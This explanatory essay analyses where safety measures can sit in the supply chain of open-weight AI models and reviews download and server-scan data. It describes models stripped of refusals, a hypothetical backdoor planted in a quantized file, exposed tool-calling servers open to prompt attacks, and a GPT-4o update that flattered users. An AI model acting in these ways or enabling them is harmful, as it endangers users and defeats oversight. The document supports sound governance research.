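# Where safety measures can be placed in the supply chain of open AI models, and the evidence that they work

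## How an open model reaches a user's computer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. Users can run an open-weight model wherever they choose, including on a laptop, a rented server or a machine with no internet connection.

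An open model's weights usually pass through several intermediaries between the developer and the user. A website hosts them, a volunteer often converts and compresses them, one program runs the model, and another installs that program. Someone could try to place a safety measure at any of these points. How well it would work depends on who acts there, what they can see and change, and how easily everyone else can bypass them.

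### From the developer to the hub

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a couple of years old and ordinary enough to serve as an example. Alibaba's Qwen team is the base-model developer, the organisation that trained the original model from which other people make versions. It has more control than any later actor. The team chose the training data, trained the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and could have kept the weights private. It published them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and pass on the files, for money or for free, as long as they keep the licence text and notices attached.

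Qwen uploaded the files to Hugging Face, the largest hosting hub, a website that stores models and serves them for download. Hugging Face puts its own holdings at more than two million models. From the upload onwards Qwen sees little. Each model's page displays a count of recent downloads, and by default an uploader learns not much more than that. A developer who wants to know more can gate the model, so that people must request access first. When Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, collected the descriptions of some 760,000 models in July 2024, gates stood in front of about 7,200 of them, and getting past one took an account and, usually, an email address. (An email address is thin evidence of who somebody is.)

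The hub sees far more, including every public file, account and download request. It can scan, label, gate or delete files. It is also the only actor in the chain with written terms for both uploaders and downloaders, since Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* cover both. One clause limits uploaders' ability to withdraw permission later. According to ConductAtlas' *Public Repository Irrevocable User License*, a page that tracks the wording of such terms, the May 2026 version says that anyone who makes a repository public grants each user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to reproduce the contents and make derivative works through the hub's services.

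People make many derivatives, which are models made from other models by further training (fine-tuning), merging several models into one, editing the weights directly, or compression. According to the hub's page for one derivative, githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has 2,625 declared fine-tunes. Githubear left the model's description empty, so a visitor cannot tell what the further training was for. Some derivatives are safeguard-stripped models, whose makers have deliberately removed the trained refusals and often advertise this with the word "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of text models fine-tuned for this purpose in the thousands.

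### Compression and repackaging

Most home users never touch the files that Qwen trained. They run a compressed version, and the reason is memory.

Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number; Mistral AI, a French developer, does so for most of the models it has released. There are 8 bits in a byte. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes up

7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB

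and the computer has to hold all of it in working memory while the model runs. An ordinary laptop with 16 GB has almost nothing left for the operating system. At 4 bits per parameter the same sum gives 3.5 GB, which fits easily.

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the method works on small blocks of parameters at a time. Each block gets its own scale, and each parameter in it is stored as a whole-number code. The runtime multiplies the code by the scale to recover an approximation of the parameter. If a block's scale is 0.02, for example, a parameter of 0.057 is stored as 3 and recovered as 0.06. Across billions of parameters, these rounding errors usually make the model only slightly worse.

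The real files are a little larger than the simple sum, because the scales take up space and the common recipes keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Qwen gives the exact parameter count as 7.61 billion. Its own repository of compressed versions lists 16-bit files totaling 15.2 GB and files in the popular "Q4_K_M" recipe totaling 4.7 GB, or about 4.9 bits per parameter. Compression also makes the model faster, because the processor must reread the weights for every fragment of text it produces. In the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize*, the standard compression tool, a model of similar size from Meta goes from 29 fragments a second at 16 bits to 72 in the same 4-bit recipe.

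A repackager is a person or group that converts or quantizes someone else's model and publishes the result. Repackaging takes very little work. On June 19, 2026, the Hugging Face user raymsm logged the process in *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GGUF*, using a rented cloud machine. Converting Qwen's files took 96 seconds, and quantizing them to 4 bits took another 85. Raymsm posted four versions with some test answers. When asked for the capital of France, the 4-bit version answered Paris. The 8-bit version produced fragments of text in several scripts, but raymsm published it anyway.

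A repackager can see every number in the model and can change any of them. No contract ties this person to Qwen beyond the conditions of the Apache licence, and none ties them to the people who download the result. Another volunteer, bigavlog, in *qwen2.5-7b-instruct-quantized*, who ran the 4-bit model on a 16 GB laptop, points readers back to Qwen's licence and disclaims any ownership of the model. Better-known repackagers have reputations to protect, and a user might instead pick LM Studio Community's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GGUF*, which a prolific volunteer called bartowski uploaded. But reputation is most of what the user has to go on. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files and found none that disclosed everything an outsider would need to rebuild the file and compare. (By working out the missing settings,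 they did manage to reproduce several exactly.)

The files are in GGUF, the format in which most models for home computers are distributed. A GGUF file holds the model's parameters and the settings that a program needs to run it. One of those settings is the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The file can also record the name of the parent model, the licence and who quantized the model. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, makes these descriptive fields optional. Whoever makes the file fills them in, and the quantize tool has an option for overwriting them, so a label such as "Qwen" doesn't prove which model the file contains.

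### The program that runs the file

To run a GGUF file, a user needs an inference runtime, the program that reads the model's parameters into memory and does the arithmetic that produces each answer. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces the history of llama.cpp, an open-source runtime that better-known programs such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so one company now employs core maintainers of the runtime and operates the hub from which the runtime fetches models.

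Users typically get the runtime through a package manager, a tool that fetches and installs software from a shared registry. Raymsm's page gives two commands for Windows. The first uses the package manager WinGet to install llama.cpp, and the second, which names raymsm's repository, makes llama.cpp download the model from Hugging Face and start it. The package manager never handles the model, so its operators could notice that someone wanted llama.cpp, and could stop offering it, but they can't see which model the user downloads next. The page also lists an install script, a ready-made program, a Docker image and the source code, so a user who couldn't get llama.cpp through WinGet could switch to another method in perhaps a minute.

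The runtime is better placed to apply safety measures because it processes every prompt and answer, and its maintainers decide which files it will load and what its default settings are. Some maintainers also run a registry. Ollama's *qwen2.5:7b-instruct*, for example, bundles the 4-bit model with a chat template, the licence and a default system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant. However, maintainers cannot see users' conversations unless they build in reporting, and they have no agreement with the repackager. llama.cpp's open-source licence also lets anyone remove a feature they dislike.

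The last link is the application. Raymsm's page has instructions for Pi, a coding assistant that users install with npm, the package manager for JavaScript software. The user sets Pi to connect to an address on the same computer and enters "none" where a commercial service would require an access key. Pi's developers can add instructions, tools or checks of their own, and the user can change the configuration. After setup, prompts and answers pass between two programs on the user's computer, without involving Qwen, Hugging Face or raymsm.

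### Harm to the user and harm by the user

Two very different worries attach to this chain, and people often discuss both under the heading of "model security".

Integrity harm is harm to the user from a file that does something the user does not want. In Liu and Tsai's central case, a repackager starts from the original weights, plants a hidden behaviour in the quantized version and publishes it as a faithful copy. A coding assistant altered this way might insert a security flaw into the user's software whenever a certain phrase appears. The repackager can sign the file cryptographically, but the signature would prove only who published it, not that it matches what Qwen released.

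Misuse harm is harm that a user does to other people with a model that works as the user wants. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes image generators that their makers built to reproduce the likeness of particular people, and that users used to make sexual images without consent. For the user, nothing is wrong with such a file: it contains no malware, it matches its description, and a perfect signature system would confirm that it arrived intact. There is no settled view of who in the supply chain should prevent this misuse. In a letter of July 30, 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, pressed Hugging Face on the same kind of imagery and asked it to set out who is responsible for preventing misuse of the tools it hosts: the hub, the person operating the tool, the developer of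 the underlying model or some outside service.

A safety measure on a user's computer depends on the user's cooperation. People want protection from harmful files, so they will leave a scanner switched on, but someone intent on misusing a model will switch off whatever safety measures they can.

In a third case, nobody means any harm. A small business might fine-tune Qwen on its own customer emails and end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 105 pairs of base models and popular derivatives. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model tended to increase the risks measured, including how often attempts to talk the model out of its refusals succeeded. Lighter methods that train only a small add-on left the risks about the same. Quantization also raised them, mostly at the extreme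 of 2 bits. Whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to remove them is a separate question for experiment. The maker of an accidentally weakened model would probably fix the problem if told about it, so labels and routine tests have a better chance of working here than against someone determined to misuse a model.

### What a safety measure can consist of

The proposals for this chain come down to eight kinds of action. Several actors could take most of them, with quite different results.

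| Intervention | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Keeping the weights private, delaying them, or giving them only to approved people | A developer gates its model |
| Filtering | Taking dangerous material out of the training data, or blocking certain prompts and answers while the model runs | An application screens requests before the model receives them |
| Changing a default | Altering what happens when the user makes no choice | A runtime loads only signed files unless the user overrides it |
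| Labelling | Attaching information that people or programs can act on | Hugging Face marks the files in LM Studio Community's repository "Safe" |
| Verifying | Checking that a file is what its publisher says it is | A user rebuilds a quantized file and compares the two |
| Removing | Taking a model or program off a site | A hub deletes a repository |
| Tracing | Working out which model came from which, or where copies are running | A hub displays a model's declared parents |
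| Recalling | Disabling or retrieving copies that people already have | A carmaker can do this; a model developer mostly cannot |

Anyone who has the weights can trivially disable a filter that sits outside the model, as Casper and colleagues point out, while filtering the training data affects what the model itself knows. The "Safe" label is based on a scan for malicious code, so it concerns only the downloader's computer. Tracing a model back to the one it was derived from depends on what people choose to declare. In Chen and colleagues' sample of popular text models, the declared parents were nearly always correct, but about a third of the derived models could not be traced through them.

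### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for every user. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better one and asked people to switch.

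A model is hard to recall once it has been downloaded, because it is an ordinary file on the user's disk and the runtime opens it without needing anyone's permission. There is also little legal recourse, because the Apache licence is irrevocable for people who keep to its terms. The nearest thing to a recall would be a llama.cpp update that blocked a particular file, but it would reach only the people who installed it. A blocklist of file fingerprints would also miss copies that had been quantized again with different settings, because this changes the bytes.

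Taking a model down still stops new downloads from that page, and Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much harder to get. But anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. In July 2025, 404 Media found 5,000 image models on Hugging Face that users had uploaded after another hub, Civitai, banned them under pressure from payment processors.

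## Arguments about what makes a point in the chain a lever

Almost everybody in the chain can do something, but it is much less clear which of their actions would change what people end up running. A lever is a point where an identifiable actor can act and the action measurably changes what users run or do. To be one, a point has to meet five conditions:

- Much of the flow passes through it. A rule at one hub has no effect on files that people fetch from another hub or copy from a friend.
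- The actor can recognise the target. A package manager such as WinGet fails here, since it never handles the models.
- The actor can refuse. Qwen could refuse before it published its weights, but not afterwards.
- Going round the point costs time, money, skill or some risk of getting caught.
- A law or an interest moves the actor. A company that sells hosting to businesses loses customers if it spreads malware, while a volunteer repackager may have no customers to lose.

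Most of this fits into a short formula:

share of harmful use prevented = C × D × (1 − S)

C is coverage, the share of harmful use that passes through the point. D is the share of that use that the actor recognises and stops, so it depends on willingness as well as ability. S is displacement, the share of people stopped at the point who obtain the same thing elsewhere.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose a hub carries 90 percent of the downloads behind some harm and catches half of them, so that C = 0.9 and D = 0.5. If four in five of the people it stops find the file elsewhere, S = 0.8 and the hub prevents

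0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.09

or 9 percent of the harmful use. If only one in ten finds it elsewhere, the result is

0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.405

or about 40 percent, from the same hub with the same detection. Perfect detection in the leaky case would raise 9 percent only to 18. So anyone proposing a measure at a hub probably needs an estimate of displacement more than they need a better classifier.

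The formula is crude. It counts every harmful use equally, whether the user makes one abusive image or a pathogen. It gives no credit for delaying someone who finds the file three weeks later, although a delay can be worth having. It leaves out the legitimate users whom a measure blocks by mistake. The three quantities also affect one another. If a hub removes many models, for example, people move to a different hub and the first hub's coverage falls. The results for two points can't simply be added together, because a person who gets round the hub is likely to be good at getting round the runtime too.

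### Why displacement depends on the kind of harm

Displacement should be low for integrity harm, because a user who learns that a model file contains malware will download a clean copy instead. The attacker can upload the file again under a new name, but then has to attract new victims. Displacement should be higher for misuse harm, because the person the measure stops still wants the model and, if it is popular, can find another copy with a web search.

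*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a 2024 report by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang from the non-profit Partnership on AI, similarly distinguishes product safety from public safety. Product safety means designing models and applications so that they don't hurt their users. Public safety extends to measures such as security protocols in biology laboratories. The report advises that product-safety policies should also aim at reckless use, which comes from ignorance or bad advice, and that deliberate misuse may call for spending on public safety. Displacement should also be low for the small business that weakens Qwen's refusals by accident, which is reckless at most.

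There are exceptions in both directions. Someone who badly wants an "uncensored" model may click past a malware warning to get it. A model made to generate images of one private individual may exist in only one repository, so if the hub deletes it, someone has to make it again.

### Where the burden should fall

Srikumar and colleagues would spread responsibility along the whole chain. Their report, which came out of an April 2024 workshop held with GitHub, the code-hosting company, lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. To counter sexual images made without consent, developers would screen the training data, hosts would moderate models tailored to making such images, application makers would add detection and a way to report abuse, and social media platforms would limit the images' spread. They would divide the work this way because an open model has no single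 operator who could do it all, and because each actor can assume that another is handling any task nobody has assigned.

The assignments are less even than the principle implies. The developer has a primary role in 12 of the 15 measures. Adapters, a group that includes fine-tuners and repackagers, have a primary role in only one, and neither runtimes nor package managers have their own column. There is also little evidence that the layers work in combination. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper in favour of layered governance, lists as an open question how to measure whether such layers reduce misuse.

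Casper and colleagues start from the user's ability to undo things. They count a technical safeguard as having distinct implications for open-weight models only if it applies to such releases and users can't trivially disable it. An output filter fails this test. Five categories pass:

- curating the training data
- training that resists tampering
- evaluations that include tampering
- releasing a model in stages
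- tracing where models came from

They leave policies such as identity checks, incident reporting and withdrawing hazardous models out of scope, without suggesting that these don't matter.

This is a good test for misuse harm but a poor one for integrity harm, where the user has little reason to disable safeguards. Evaluation and tracing help another actor recognise a target, which raises D at that actor's point in the chain if the actor can refuse, but they don't stop anyone by themselves.

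*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these proposals. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. An earlier framework for models in general had relied on identity checks, restrictions on a hosted model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. All three require the developer to control the connection between user and model. Tse and colleagues argue that without that control, the burden shifts to training, hosts and society. During training, developers can filter the data before the weights exist. After release, the main remaining levers for identity checks and usage monitoring are distribution platforms and downstream deployers, according to the framework. It also considers society's own defences when setting the limit for release, so the same model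 could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't.

A developer has an obvious interest in shifting the burden to others in the supply chain, but the framework also requires a lot of developers before release. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had completed its safety evaluations. Usage monitoring is the weaker part of the framework. A platform can monitor a model it runs for customers, but Srikumar and colleagues accept that monitoring may be infeasible once people run the model on their own devices. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, reaches the same conclusion and turns to governing the hardware instead. In the formula, C is close to zero for local use, however attentive the platform is.

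Some of the best places for safety measures may lie outside the chain. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) observes that writing disinformation is easier than spreading it, so the platforms that control its reach are better places to intervene than the model. Someone trying to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory work, and a DNA supplier can screen customers without knowing whether they used a model, or which one.

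### Does friction stop anyone?

One defence of imperfect measures is that most people who might misuse a model have limited skill and patience, so even a small obstacle will stop many of them. Tse and colleagues make a similar argument for add-on filters, which they expect to deter at least the unsophisticated actors.

The trouble is that people share their work. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use a frontier open model into four tiers:

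- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model
- well-resourced actors, whose money and computing power are comparable to a developer's

Ordinary users cannot strip a model's safeguards on their own, but once a professional team has done so and published the modified model, those users can download it.

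The cost of stripping a model of its safeguards is thus paid once for everybody. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack needing thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If stripping a model cost $50 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be half a cent each. A safeguard ten times as expensive to remove would raise that to five cents. Ordinary users could therefore be affected by how hard it is to find a stripped model, but hardly by how hard it is to make one.

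Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reach a similar position on sexual images made without consent. They think it is infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, because many run on a phone or laptop. But they think it is feasible and warranted to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to this abuse, because ready-made models let non-experts produce such images. They expect some of the misuse to continue on smaller or encrypted platforms. Srikumar and colleagues also note that the hub's enforcement depends on user accounts, so it reaches people who upload models better than people who download them.

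Hardware is another source of friction. The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But someone who can't run a model with its safeguards removed could still use it through a hosting service, and smaller models keep improving.

How well friction works also depends on who is attempting the misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes, including money, organisation and time horizon as well as technical skill. Somebody with months to search will look harder for another source than somebody acting on impulse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of would-be misusers are casual, with a displacement rate of S = 0.3, and 10 percent are determined,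 with S = 0.95. Average displacement is then 0.365, and the hub from the earlier example prevents about 29 percent of misuse. But if the determined 10 percent cause 80 percent of the damage, displacement weighted by damage is 0.82, and the hub prevents only about 8 percent of the damage. Friction looks worth having against common, low-effort abuse such as sexual images of classmates, but it is a weak defence against a rare catastrophe.

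### What does the model add?

The marginal-risk objection is that a control achieves little if the model adds little to what people can already get. Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test for this added risk. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added considerable risk for sexual images made without consent and little for automated detection of software vulnerabilities.

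This is an argument about displacement with a longer list of substitutes. If a hub turns someone away, they may go to another hub, a closed model, a search engine or a textbook. If any of those would serve them equally well, S is close to 1 and no point in the chain is a lever for that harm.

The objection is sound as a demand for evidence, but the answer goes out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate vulnerability detection. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year, so the low rating for vulnerability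 detection needs to be reassessed.

A second reply concerns the baseline against which a new model's risk is judged. Thinking Machines, an American developer, released its open-weight model Inkling partly because models at least as capable in dangerous domains were already available to download. It reached that view after testing a version of Inkling with the refusals trained away, and it says that matching existing models is not a sufficient reason to release. OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that such a comparison relies on "a moving target", with no outside oversight. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so increases in risk that look acceptable individually can compound. If ten successive releases each raised some risk by 5 percent (an invented figure), the total increase would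 be 63 percent. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their test can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover harms that nobody has thought of. The test is also hard for a developer to use alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to open. Displacement then undoes the benefit of the cautious company's decision, unless the others hold back too.

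### Who gains power from a control?

Whoever controls a point with high coverage already has a lot of power, and a duty to police it gives them more. Bommasani and colleagues argue that closed developers decide for everyone which uses are acceptable, whereas people who build on open models can decide for themselves. They add that a rule can burden some developers more than others even if it treats them all alike. If developers were liable for whatever derivatives of their models produce, for example, companies that publish weights would carry a risk they can't control, while companies that keep weights private would not.

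One reply is that openness spreads power less than its supporters suggest. Kapoor and colleagues themselves doubt that open models will reduce concentration in the markets for computing power and specialised hardware. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes critics who think that claims of openness entrench leading firms, though Foster also expects other companies to learn from what those firms give away. Power is also concentrated in the local part of the chain, where Lee and colleagues describe Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point" because its services cover hosting, file conversion and the loading of models into runtimes. Exempting Hugging Face from duties would not remove that power.

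The amount of discretion a control gives a hub also matters. The objection is much stronger when the hub decides which general-purpose models are too dangerous for the public, because that decision leaves a great deal of room for the hub's own politics, while deciding whether a file contains malware leaves little.

Lee and colleagues would rather keep the infrastructure portable and interoperable, so that no single company can impose its terms on everyone else. But if users can switch hubs and runtimes easily, so can the people a hub is trying to stop from misusing models, and displacement increases. Malware scanning mostly avoids this trade-off, because users have no reason to leave a hub over a scan that protects them.

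## What counts of downloads and servers show about who holds control

Coverage is the easiest of the formula's three quantities to measure. Hugging Face logs downloads from its site, and researchers can scan the internet for model servers. Several groups have used these sources to work out whose models people download and run.

### Whose files people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the largest count, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which let the team use its internal logs.

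Raw download figures include a lot of machine traffic, so the researchers counted one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. When calculating market shares, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. Some old models are still downloaded automatically. For example, automated tests for the runtime vLLM keep fetching OPT-125M, an old and tiny model that hardly anyone uses.

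They measured concentration mainly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each market share and adding up the squares. If one developer has 60 percent of downloads and four others have 10 percent each, the index is

0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration, here 2.5. Ten developers with 10 percent each would give an index of 0.1. Longpre and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one party has everything. The first index is more useful for finding points of control, because large shares dominate it and its inverse roughly indicates how many parties someone would have to persuade. The Gini coefficient will be high on any site where hundreds of thousands of hobby projects get almost no downloads.

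Until late 2022, three American companies (Google, Meta and OpenAI) had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists began making their own versions of it, and downloads became much less concentrated. The share held by companies from all countries fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time around Chinese developers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1 percent of downloads and the United States 15.8 percent. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 percent.

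LM Studio Community, the repackager that offers a compressed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trains no base models but had the most downloads of any uploader in that last year. Its share was 16.4 percent, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. With two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, the share rises to more than 22 percent. Each download counts toward the uploader's share, so a Qwen model downloaded from LM Studio Community does not count toward China's. The 17.1 percent therefore understates how much people rely on parameters that Chinese companies trained. Srikumar and colleagues' plan for sharing out responsibility gave repackagers hardly any of it, which looks odd given their share of downloads.

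The data cleaning removes some of the models most relevant to misuse harm. The 200-download threshold excludes about a million models, more than half of those on the hub, although they make up only 2.4 percent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues also counted only models that were still public when they collected the data. If someone made a model that generates images of a classmate, and Hugging Face deleted it after forty downloads, it would be excluded both for having too few downloads and for no longer being public.

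The count also covers every kind of AI model, including small ones that sort text or detect objects in pictures. Models that generate text made up about a fifth of downloads in 2025, and the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, roughly one-nineteenth the size of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### The narrower count of language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks only mainline language models from well-known developers, about 1,500 in all, from November 2023 to March 2026. In its data, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models.

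Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese total. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, or 46 percent of the 2.04 billion across the three regions, while Meta's Llama had 476 million, or 23 percent. These percentages are approximate, because Lambert and Brand elsewhere put the total for the models they cover at over 3 billion. In February 2026 alone, Qwen models had 154 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight developers' models combined. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, despite its age, had reached 134 million downloads by May 23, 2026.

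Qwen's lead is recent. Lambert and Brand also tracked which models people choose as the starting point for new derivatives, excluding GGUF conversions. Mistral had the largest share in December 2023, at 57 percent. Meta peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. If a regulator had negotiated an agreement with Mistral at the end of 2023, another company's models would have been the most popular starting point within a year.

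Which developer has the most downloads also depends on model size. Qwen has 44 percent of downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which fit on home computers. Models of this size make up about three-quarters of all the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has 47 percent, and the ten most downloaded also include models from Meta, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. This affects which developers to persuade to adopt safety measures, because the well-resourced actors who most worry Tse and colleagues can run these larger models.

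Downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model. Lambert and Brand compared them with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models and counts the text processed. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 31 percent of OpenRouter's open-model traffic. The electronics company Xiaomi had 27 percent, from a model released only in December that was not comparably prominent in the download figures. Longpre and colleagues had considered OpenRouter's data but decided against using it, because the service has a limited selection of users and models and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Downloads and OpenRouter figures both have gaps, but both show Chinese models gaining share. On OpenRouter, their share of open-model traffic rose from under 3 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months.

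In its own review, published in March, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41 percent of the past year's downloads to Chinese models and counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family. It also stated that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 percent of all downloads, which appears to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for 2,875 models, which are all those that reached the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Downloads are still very concentrated when half go to fewer than 3,000 of nearly two million models.

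*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) measures use in science, based on the models that researchers name in their papers. In papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight choices and Qwen nearly half. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7 percent. Researchers are not typical users, but those who name a model in a paper have at least run it.

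| What people counted | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, credited to the uploader (Longpre and colleagues) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| Downloads of all models (Hugging Face) | Year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Cumulative downloads of mainline language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Open-weight models in single-family research papers (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | Published August 2026 | 60.5% |
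| New derivatives of mainline language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| Open-model traffic on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% |

Estimates of the Chinese share of open models range from 17 to 73 percent. The lowest comes from the oldest data and credits a large part of the downloads to repackagers and hobbyists not assigned to a country. The higher ones leave out the hobbyists' image models and most of the repackagers. For a safety measure that Alibaba would build into Qwen, the higher figures are more appropriate, because a repackaged Qwen model starts out with whatever Alibaba trained into it. For a measure that the uploader has to carry out, such as publishing compression settings, Longpre and colleagues' way of counting is the right one.

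All these download counts share some flaws. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once and then serve it to any number of customers, while automated tests download small models repeatedly. Counts of Hugging Face downloads also miss downloads from other sources, such as Ollama's registry and the Chinese site ModelScope.

### What people run on servers that strangers can reach

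A scan of the internet avoids some of these problems because it finds models on computers that are switched on. Over 293 days, the security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys looked for computers running Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

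The total overstates the size of the network. The team saw 36 percent of the hosts exactly once. Another 13 percent, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and produced about 76 percent of the sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. Many looked like decoys that security firms set up to attract attackers, since they seemed to be running dozens of unrelated services at once. Excluding the suspicious hosts left about 10,600, and only 1,500 of those answered when Censys sent their models a question. SentinelLABS mentions no filter for decoys, and one home computer may appear as several hosts if its address changes. A reasonable guess is that roughly ten thousand real machines were open at any one time in 2025, and that considerably fewer would have answered a stranger's requests.

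The hosts' owners are scattered. SentinelLABS traced the hosts to more than 4,000 separate networks. It found 32 percent at the largest cloud companies and 32 percent on telecom and residential connections. For 16 to 19 percent, depending on the method, it couldn't identify the type of network.

The models vary far less than the owners. SentinelLABS ranked Llama first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third, whether it weighted the families by sightings, hosts or days online. The 4-bit "Q4_K_M" quantization format was on 48 percent of hosts. The ranking describes 2025 and is probably out of date. Llama was first while Qwen was already overtaking it in downloads, as one would expect if people leave old models on their machines for a long time.

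SentinelLABS also found that more than 48 percent of the exposed hosts advertised tool-calling, meaning that the model can request actions from other programs, such as running code or reading a file. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk because a stranger could use prompts to get private documents from such a model. However, the figure shows only that the models can request tools, and it is unknown how many owners had connected any.

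The scan found 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum, because the scan could read only the instructions that servers disclose, and a model stripped of its safeguards needs no such instructions. Strangers could also use an ordinary exposed model to write spam or phishing messages, at the owner's expense and with no company watching for abuse. For people whose own computers are too weak to run a model, these servers are one more substitute, so they raise displacement a little.

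SentinelLABS calls the overall pattern a "governance inversion". One company is accountable for a hosted model, but accountability for open models is spread across the people who run them on thousands of home networks and small servers. These people mostly depend on a few model families from a few developers. The developers' release decisions shape what all these machines can do, but the developers cannot see or switch off any of them.

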